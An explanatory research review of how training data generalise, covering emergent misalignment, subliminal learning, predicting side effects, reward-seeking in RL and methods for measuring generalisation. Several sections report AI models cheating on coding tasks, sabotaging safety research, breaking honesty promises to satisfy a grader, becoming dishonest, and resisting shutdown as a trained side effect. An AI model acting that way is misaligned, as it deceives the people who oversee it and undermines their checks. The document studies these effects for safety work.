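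Other researchers have reproduced the main result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares training on insecure code with training on secure code in four model families, and alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. But the effect varies between models and between checkpoints of the same model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which tests models with 4 to 671 billion weights, cites an earlier experiment that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In its own tests, models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), though these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

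In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on several datasets of incorrect advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Some of the advice was absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some was wrong in subtle, technical ways. The subtle errors had a slightly larger effect, so removing only the obvious ones would leave some of the most harmful examples in place.

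### Why the change is broad

One explanation is that the data select a character the model can already imitate. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its text, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. Training on an answer makes the model more like the characters who would give that answer. In simplified form, this is a calculation of odds:

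new odds of a malicious character = old odds × (chance that a malicious character gives the answer ÷ chance that a helpful one does)

If a malicious character is ten times as likely as a benign one to hide a flaw in someone's code, six independent examples multiply the odds that the character is malicious by a million. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds hardly change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation accounts for both the misbehaviour and the control. Anthropic similarly reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this.

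*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by using sparse autoencoders to compare the internal features of four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become stronger, and features related to safety and to being an assistant had become weaker. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models reduced misbehaviour to nearly its level before fine-tuning. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Confirming that such stories are the source would require retraining a model without them.

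Another explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) attributes this finding to Soligo and colleagues. The compression account of learning suggests that this is because "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical". If every training example is medical, both rules fit the data equally well, as with the cows on grass and goats on sand. The extra condition then makes the rule longer without making the data any shorter to describe, so a learner biased toward short rules will leave it out.

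A third explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. If the directions for insecure code and malice have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the model's internal activity one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second. Graham and colleagues credit this explanation to Minegishi and colleagues, and add that correlations in the training data determine which features interfere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) takes a related approach, criticising the reliance on persona features and examining whether the spread follows similarities that the base model represented before fine-tuning.

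These explanations are compatible. Overlapping features could make a broad change easy, and that change could take the form of a malicious persona. But a persona can't be necessary for every case of unexpected spread, because the same pattern appears in a small network trained on data that contain no characters.

### Which tasks a change reaches

That network comes from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), which examines where misalignment spreads. The researchers first made 12 narrow datasets in ordinary language by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one dataset, then tested it on all 12.

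Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on medical tutoring should therefore check its tutoring in finance before its summaries of medical articles. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both allow the model to tell the user what to do. Prompts differed in how much room they left for a harmful answer that still made sense, with an open question about a risky investment leaving much more than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

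To control pretraining as well, Askin and colleagues trained a small network on artificial sequences. Each task had two possible answers, such as the last or first step in a sequence. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither was harmful. They trained the network to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer in one task and one subject. The network began to give misaligned answers elsewhere too.

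The spread was wider for tasks the network had learned well, though this comparison covers only six tasks. The researchers suggest that a well-learned task uses the same computations in every subject, so changing them in one subject changes them in the others. The composition of the pretraining data mattered mainly for hard tasks. These are the increases in the misaligned answer in subjects absent from fine-tuning:

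| Share of misaligned answers in pretraining | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15–18% | About 7% |
| 100% | 15–18% | About 15% |

For the easiest task, the figure stayed within that range whatever the pretraining data contained. For the hardest, the spread also grew as a share of the effect in the subject used for fine-tuning, from 20% to 37%. A developer therefore can't assume that the same fine-tuning data will have equally narrow effects on two models with different pretraining.

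Reversing the damage depended less on the choice of data. In the ordinary-language experiment, fine-tuning on good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever task had caused it. These models had already been through extensive safety training, which may have made the good behaviour easy to restore.

### Harmless-looking data

Training examples can affect a model's behaviour broadly even when they contain nothing misleading or harmful. Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were living in the 19th century. The persona account explains this easily, because the people who used those names lived then.

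Graham and colleagues looked for the same effect in data that a company might plausibly use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with measured, factually defensible answers that leaned right, and trained another copy on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The data mentioned no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. To measure the spread, another model scored each answer's political position from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the original model's average:

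shift on a topic = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

The right-leaning data moved answers to the right on most topics, and the left-leaning data moved them to the left. The shifts appeared in answers about criminal justice, medicine and, to a smaller extent, everyday matters such as holiday plans. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the change.

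Even a dataset of 100 questions about songs and artists, with answers recommending country music, had an effect. The model trained on it scored 0.65 for extremity on questions designed to elicit hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original model. However, this measure doesn't cleanly show an ideology. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28 on the hard-right questions and 0.31 on the hard-left ones, so it had evidently become more likely to go along with leading questions of both kinds. The shifts on ordinary topics are better evidence of a political direction.

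The tone of training data can affect a model's behaviour even when the facts are right. One dataset contained accurate answers about food safety, written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The model trained on it scored 0.58 for pushing back when users expressed dangerous delusions, compared with 0.74 for the original model.

One case suggests that such effects also occur in commercial models. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that Claude Opus 4.7 was trained on a dataset of business skills. Only after releasing the model did Anthropic discover that this dataset had made it more dishonest.

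### Mixing in ordinary examples

One precaution is to dilute the narrow data with ordinary conversations, but Graham and colleagues report that the ideological shift survived this. With insecure code, dilution can leave misalignment that standard questions miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless chats. Versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions at every proportion tested. But when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers, and the rate rose with the proportion of insecure code in the mixture. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

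This is what one would expect if the model learns a broad rule because it is shorter. "Misbehave" is the wrong answer in the added chats, so the condition "if this looks like coding" now saves more bits than it takes to state. The model then learns to misbehave only when a prompt looks like coding. A developer who dilutes a suspicious dataset should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble that dataset as well as on general ones.

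### Passing on a trait through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that appear unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, code or written reasoning, even after the researchers had removed anything suspicious from the data.

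The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point, and in Cloud and colleagues' tests it generally failed when they had different ones. A tiny network with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, illustrates why. Its answer to a number problem is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training raises the teacher's a to 2, so the teacher answers 2 to the number problem. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to give that answer. Gradient descent raises both its weights to 1, because both contribute equally to the answer. Its preference for owls therefore rises from 0 to 1, although its training data contained nothing about owls. If the student were a different network, in which the preference for owls is a − b, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

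The general argument is similar. Let δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how each weight affects the outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to

η·JᵀJδ

The dot product of this step and δ is η·|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are, a small step either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or doesn't move them in that direction at all. The argument fails if the models started from different weights, because the difference between their outputs then reflects much more than the trait.

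Askin and colleagues tested three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher. Every student started from the same aligned model as its teacher. The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers:

| Training method | After varied, harmless prompts | After mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student copies the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
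| Student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%. The bottom row is the most surprising because those students never trained on text the teacher had written. In a similar test on another model, discarding the student's own misaligned answers before each update made no difference.

Students trained on mathematics picked up much less misalignment, even though they saw over six times as many examples per pass. But when students matched the teacher's probabilities on correct answers from the original mathematics dataset, their misalignment rate was 21.8%. Those answers were harmless and the teacher hadn't written them, so the trait must have come through the teacher's probabilities.

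A further experiment on Qwen3-14B separated the effect of the teacher from that of the text. One teacher had been misaligned on medical tutoring and another on summarising sports articles. The medical teacher's students averaged about 52% misaligned answers, whether they trained on its text or on the other model's. The sports teacher's students averaged 13% to 16%. The teacher therefore largely determined which behaviour the students picked up, while the choice of prompts affected how much of it they picked up.

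A developer who trains a model on another model's output therefore needs to test the source model as well as read its output, especially if both were built from the same base model.

### Predicting side effects from a dataset

Ideally, a developer would find side effects before training. Ye and colleagues built a large collection of test cases for this purpose. For each target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the 19th century, they had language models write or select datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking conversations. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on each dataset and kept the datasets that made the behaviour more common, which left 6,575 across eight behaviours. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

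Of the datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models tested, including some from a different family. The effects therefore come largely from the data rather than from quirks of one model, so forecasting them is possible in principle. But many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again.

To see how well people can predict the effects, Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read the datasets and pick one of the eight behaviours. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions on a selection of 64 datasets. Many datasets produced several behaviours, so there were two ways to score an answer:

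| | Any behaviour the dataset produced | Only the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| A version of GPT-5.6 | 86% | 57% |

The column for the target behaviour is more informative. About 67% of the 64 datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have scored about the same on the looser measure, which is higher than the researchers' score. GPT-5.6 often gave that answer when it missed the target. Still, 57% is far above the 12.5% that a fixed answer would score on the stricter measure.

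These figures don't show how well a forecaster would do in practice. The participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a list of eight, whereas a developer has to decide whether there is an effect at all and which of many possible behaviours to check. But the collection over-represents effects that are hard to foresee, so the effects of ordinary datasets may be easier to predict.

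An alternative that takes little compute is to put a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt and ask it about unrelated subjects. When Graham and colleagues did this with five examples at a time, the answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less far. The method can therefore reveal a likely side effect, but it will tend to underestimate the effect's size and may miss the most extreme answers.

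### Predictions from inside the model

A forecaster can also use a model's internal activity. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and fine-tuned open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then tested each model in situations where two values recommended different actions. If a model acted on a value in a proportion a of cases before training and a′ afterwards, the effect was

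G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a)/a if it is lower

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% gives G = 0.5, because training closed half the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

To predict G, the researchers represented each value by the difference in the model's activity between answers that follow the value and answers that go against it. They assumed that training on a value would have more effect on values with similar representations. The best of these methods produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, compared with only 0.05 for comparing written descriptions of the values. Values with similar descriptions are therefore not especially likely to change together, and a developer can't predict side effects just by reading a list of intended traits.

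Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. No method based on similarity could therefore have reached a correlation above about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is well below that limit. It could help a developer decide which values to test first, but not predict whether a particular value will change.

The prompt used during fine-tuning also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and more local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the new behaviour spreads, whereas training under a more distinctive prompt mostly changes the local one.

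They measured this with four behaviours, including flattery, cheating on coding tasks and mentioning goblins. For each they trained models under 15 different system prompts, and calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Prompts that moved it further led to narrower effects, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The goblin habit spread widely when the training prompt was the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant".

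Zhao and colleagues changed the distance directly and found that the spread changed too, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then taught it flattery under that prompt. The flattery spread more widely, with its narrowness falling from 26 percentage points to about 6. They also limited the spread by adding a penalty that keeps the model's responses close to those of a reference persona. In a reinforcement learning experiment, this penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, while preserving the improvement in accuracy.

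### Varied training and reward-seeking

In many of the earlier examples, models learned better rules from more varied data. Photographs from more farms make it harder for a model to memorise each farm, and small models learned the hierarchical rule when they were trained on more sentence structures. By the same reasoning, more varied tasks in reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking, an unwelcome strategy that works on all of them. A reward-seeking model finds out what the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) rewards and does that.

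Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 100 updates, and each one multiplies the odds of any successful strategy by 1.1. At the start, reward-seeking is 1,000 times rarer than a habit that works in only one environment. With a single environment, both grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800, so reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. With ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit gets only ten updates and grows by a factor of about 2.6, while reward-seeking still gets all 100. Reward-seeking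 ends up about five times as common as any one habit.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a fuller toy model. However unlikely reward-seeking is at the start, it can come to dominate if the training environments are varied enough. The less likely it was, the more variety is needed, roughly following a power law. Neither calculation shows that reward-seeking must dominate in practice, because doing what the developers intended also works across environments. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, variety alone doesn't favour either strategy, but where the grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking scores higher.

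For the same reason, the two are hard to tell apart by watching a model in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. If the two copies behave differently, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards.

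They applied this to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
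| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the later checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so believing that finishing was rewarded didn't make it less honest, but believing that honesty was rewarded made it much more honest. Such a model may therefore behave well only while it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

The trend also appeared in morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more often, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

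These measurements show reward-seeking rising as one run continued, but they don't test the hypothesis about variety, which would require comparing runs of equal length on more and less varied tasks. The rise may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3, which compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers and found no increase. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this result doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but developers should measure reward-seeking in their own models instead of assuming that reinforcement learning always increases it.

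## Measuring whether a change of data improved generalisation

After changing a model's training data, a developer has to find out whether the model improved only on inputs like the new examples or on others too. A higher score on held-out examples from the same dataset isn't enough to show this, because models with similar scores on those examples can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

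The held-out score can rise when the model hasn't improved, because changing the training data often changes the held-out examples too. Suppose a model gets 80% of the original pictures right, and the developer doubles the dataset by adding easier pictures, of which the model gets 96% right. The model will score 88% on a held-out sample of the new mixture, although it is no better at the original task. The developer should therefore choose the tests before changing the data, and run both the old and new models on all of them.

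### Tests at increasing distance

"Out-of-distribution" covers everything from a slightly different photograph to a different world. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the range with a network that learns to recognise forks, a task its author's laboratory once worked on:

| Test picture | What is new |
|---|---|
| A fork from the training set, seen from a held-out angle | Almost nothing |
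| Another fork of similar design | The individual fork |
| A four-tined fork, after training on three and five tines | A value between familiar ones |
| A six-tined fork, after training on three to five | A value outside the familiar range |
| A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below | Material, tines, angle and lighting together |

The essay puts most tests of language models at about the second level. Its author worries about failures at the last level, where, for example, a model trained as a chatbot might have to make decisions about running the world.

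The same approach works for a change of data. Suppose a developer adds 500 photographs of cows on one beach, hoping that the model will stop relying on grass to recognise cows. The test most similar to the added data uses held-out photographs from that beach, the next uses other beaches, and the third uses cows on snow or in a street. An improvement on the first test alone suggests that the model has learned that beach. If the model also improves on snow, it probably relies less on what the cow is standing on.

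Each test should include goats as well as cows, because a model that has only started to answer "cow" more often will do better on any test that contains only cows, however far that test is from the training data. The developer should also keep the original test to see what the new data have made worse.

For dispositions, near and far tests can give different answers, as they did when OpenAI tried documents about well-behaved AIs on agent tasks.

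### Looking for test items in the training data

A distant test is no longer distant if the training data contains its items or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it is a particular danger when comparing two datasets, because the new one may contain test items that the old one lacked.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for copies of standard test pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They used a CLIP model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and scored each test picture t by its closest match in the training set:

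similarity(t) = the largest value of cos(t, x) over all training pictures x

The cosine is close to 1 for near-copies. It depends on both subject and style, so a drawing of a dog will usually have a higher cosine with another drawing of a dog than with a photograph of one.

ImageNet-Sketch is a test set of black-and-white sketches of the things in ImageNet. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. Ordinary held-out tests can also overlap with their training data. In ImageNet, 2.67% of the validation pictures had near-duplicates in the training set.

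Given these shares, the copies could add at most 3.1 percentage points to a model's score, even if it got every duplicated sketch right and would otherwise have got them all wrong. Pictures that are similar without being copies could matter more, because there are far more of them. A CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with near-copies in it.

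That comparison doesn't prove the matches helped, since common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have matches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained the model after removing 50, 100 or 150 million pictures from a collection of 200 million. Removing the pictures most similar to the test reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. Removing the least similar ones did little harm, and a model trained on 100 million well-chosen pictures did as well as one trained on the full collection on the tests used to choose them.

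Overlap between test and training data is harder to detect in text, because a translated or reworded question shares few words with the original. The training data may also contain the same problem in another form, like the equivalent sequences of operations in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Once a developer has found the affected test items, the simplest remedy is to drop them and score both models again on the rest. Removing the matching examples from the training data shows more directly what they contributed, but it requires retraining.

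### Gains beyond the usual trend

Better models usually do better on unfamiliar inputs too, so a rise in out-of-distribution accuracy may reflect general improvement. Effective robustness is the part of that accuracy which general improvement doesn't explain. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, credit the measure to Rohan Taori and colleagues and define it as

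effective robustness = A_out − T(A_in)

A_in and A_out are the model's accuracies on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. T is a trend, fitted to a set of baseline models, that predicts a model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy.

| Model (invented numbers) | A_in | A_out | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
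| More of the same data | 80% | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| More varied data | 75% | 66% | 60% | 6 points |

Adding more of the same data and adding more varied data both raise out-of-distribution accuracy to 66%. More of the same data moves the model up along the trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, which counts as no gain in effective robustness, while more varied data lifts it 6 points above that trend. Users benefit equally from either model on the unfamiliar inputs, so a developer should report plain accuracy as well as effective robustness. Effective robustness helps to explain the improvement and suggests whether buying more of the old data would have achieved the same accuracy.

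Fitting the trend takes more than two models. According to Fang and colleagues, earlier work found that training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. A developer can therefore fit the trend by training several models on random subsets of the original data.

One experiment shows how far a model can move along a trend. A CLIP model trained on pictures with their original captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Another, trained on the same pictures with captions of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name, reached 50.5%, with no gain in effective robustness.

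A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose the trend predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of 57% for a model with an in-distribution accuracy of 75%, and 21% for one with 37.5%. If the first model is on the trend and half its answers are replaced with random guesses among 1,000 classes, its accuracies fall to about 28.5% out of distribution and 37.5% in distribution, which puts it more than 7 points above the trend. Fang and colleagues found that some ways of wording CLIP's prompts increased effective robustness by lowering accuracy. Comparisons are safest between models with similar in-distribution accuracy.

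### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was unusually robust. On ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, most models trained on ImageNet scored 12 percentage points lower than on the original test, while CLIP models scored 6 points lower. CLIP differed from those models in several ways at once. It was trained on 400 million pictures from varied sources, learned from captions instead of class labels, used prompts, and had a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each picture to its own caption.

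Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately. The work on random subsets had already ruled out dataset size alone. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with that text and another on the same images with their class labels. Both models followed the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

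They also tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of 15 million Flickr pictures and removing almost all the language. The model first learned from the pictures alone, and then from class names found by searching the captions for matching words. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the out-of-distribution tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Prompts and contrastive losses did not explain the robustness either, which left the training distribution as the remaining explanation. Captions still helped indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a large, varied collection without labelling it by hand.

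This is strong evidence against the other explanations, but it doesn't show which property of the data matters. A model might learn more general features from the varied collection, or the collection might contain pictures like those in the tests. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it may not be for one trained on images from across the web, which include many sketches.

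Mayilvahanan and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate these possibilities. For each test picture, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that match was. The remaining collection was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. CLIP models trained on such collections did worse on some tests, but their performance stayed high overall, so close matches to individual test pictures can't explain most of that performance.

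The remaining collection could still contain many sketches, as long as none was too close to a test picture. In later work from 2024, Mayilvahanan and other colleagues separated the web pictures by style and found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on a style depended on having seen that style in training. The two results are compatible. Together they support the claim that varied data made CLIP robust partly by bringing the test styles into its training distribution, which is a narrower claim than the early enthusiasm for CLIP suggested.

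### Predicting how far a trained persona spreads

Similar trends may apply to unwanted behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models from several families on either unsafe advice or excessive flattery. The unsafe advice was about medicine or extreme sports, and the flattery was in answers to legal or medical questions. They then measured how often each model showed the trait in the subject it was trained on (p_in) and in another subject, such as do-it-yourself repairs (p_out), and fitted

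Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches both ends of the scale, where a curve of percentages would flatten. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so the researchers calculated the rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k is the number of answers with the trait and n is the total number of answers.

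Here is what two such lines predict, both with an invented α of −0.5:

| Rate in the trained subject | Rate elsewhere if β = 0.7 | Rate elsewhere if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 54% | 44% |

For 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved models along this line. So when a setting made unsafe advice rarer in other subjects, it did so mainly because the model had learned less of it during training.

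The slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers training updated. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 0.82 when training updated the whole model, 1.15 when it updated only the first three layers and 0.69 for only the last three. A shallower slope limits the spread once the trait is well learned, as in the bottom row of the table, but not necessarily before then. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers training updated, with similar rates inside and outside the trained subject.

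The predictions were less reliable for models not used to fit the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the other four, the median share of variation explained was 94% for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B's slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so a line fitted to those models would have overstated how quickly OLMo-3-7B's bad medical advice increased. The researchers also cite work from 2025 showing that noisy data and benchmark design can affect such trends.

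Each line also applies to only one pair of subjects, and fitting it requires measurements in both. The method can save a developer from testing every new version of a model in full, but it can't predict the effect on an untested subject. It sets a stricter standard for claims that a new dataset limits the spread of a trait, requiring the new model to fall below the line rather than just further down it.

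### What an average hides

A developer also needs separate results for each group, as medical AI shows. In an interview in lookKIT (2026), the magazine of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the researchers Dana Mahr and Nora Weinberger say that clinical studies long excluded women. Weinberger says that an algorithm trained on such data would reliably recognise men's heart-attack symptoms but miss those more typical of women, such as nausea and exhaustion.

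The interview gives no accuracy figures, but an example shows how an average could hide the problem. Suppose men account for 70% of the heart attacks in a test set, and new training data raise the detection rate for men from 90% to 95% but lower it for women from 70% to 64%. The overall rate rises from 84% to 85.7%, so the change looks like an improvement.

Many researchers don't record the information they would need to notice this. Mahr and Weinberger reviewed 31 studies of digital twins (computer models of individual patients), and over a third never mentioned sex or gender. The problem extends beyond heart disease. *Healthcare in Europe* reports that four AI models for diagnosing cancer from tissue slides, tested on 20 types of cancer, were all less accurate for some groups defined by race, gender or age.

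Separate results for each group won't reveal every fault. According to lookKIT, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, systematically read too high for Black patients. If a test uses readings from the same device as the correct answers, a model that reproduces the device's error will appear accurate for every group.

Results by group are also noisier, because each group has fewer examples. For an accuracy p measured on n independent examples, the standard error is

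√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 69% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 examples. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 50 right, although a model with a true accuracy of 94% would do that about once in 22 tests.

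Suppose a model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly before a change of data and 44 after it. Because both versions answered the same questions, the developer can look at only those that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the new version corrected six mistakes and made two new ones. Eight flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

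Choosing the group with the lowest score can also make a change of data look more effective than it was. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, and each group is tested with 50 examples, the lowest measured score will typically be about 71% by chance. A developer who then adds training data for that group and tests the new model on 50 fresh examples from it will probably see a gain of about 9 points even if the added data had no effect. Testing the old model on the same fresh examples would reveal the mistake.

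### Seeds, compute and later training

A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures. If a developer trains one model on the old data and one on the new, the standard error of the difference from this source alone is 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be luck. Training with five seeds on each dataset reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points. However, running more seeds on the same 50 test examples doesn't make those examples more representative.

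The comparison should also hold the amount of computation constant. Adding data usually means training for longer, which may help regardless of what the data contain. Suppose out-of-distribution accuracy is 60% with the original data and 66% after adding new documents. If training on more of the original kind of data for the same number of steps gives 64%, only 2 of the 6 points are due to the choice of documents. Both models also need equally careful tuning, because tuning alone accounted for large differences on Waterbirds.

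Finally, the developer should repeat the tests on the model that people will use. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Anders Andreassen and colleagues in which the effective robustness of pretrained models fell almost continuously during fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning normally raises accuracy on the task. Later training can also undo the effect of a data change on a language model, as it did with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about compassion for animals. A developer who changes the midtraining data should therefore give the models trained with and without the change the same post-training and compare them again.
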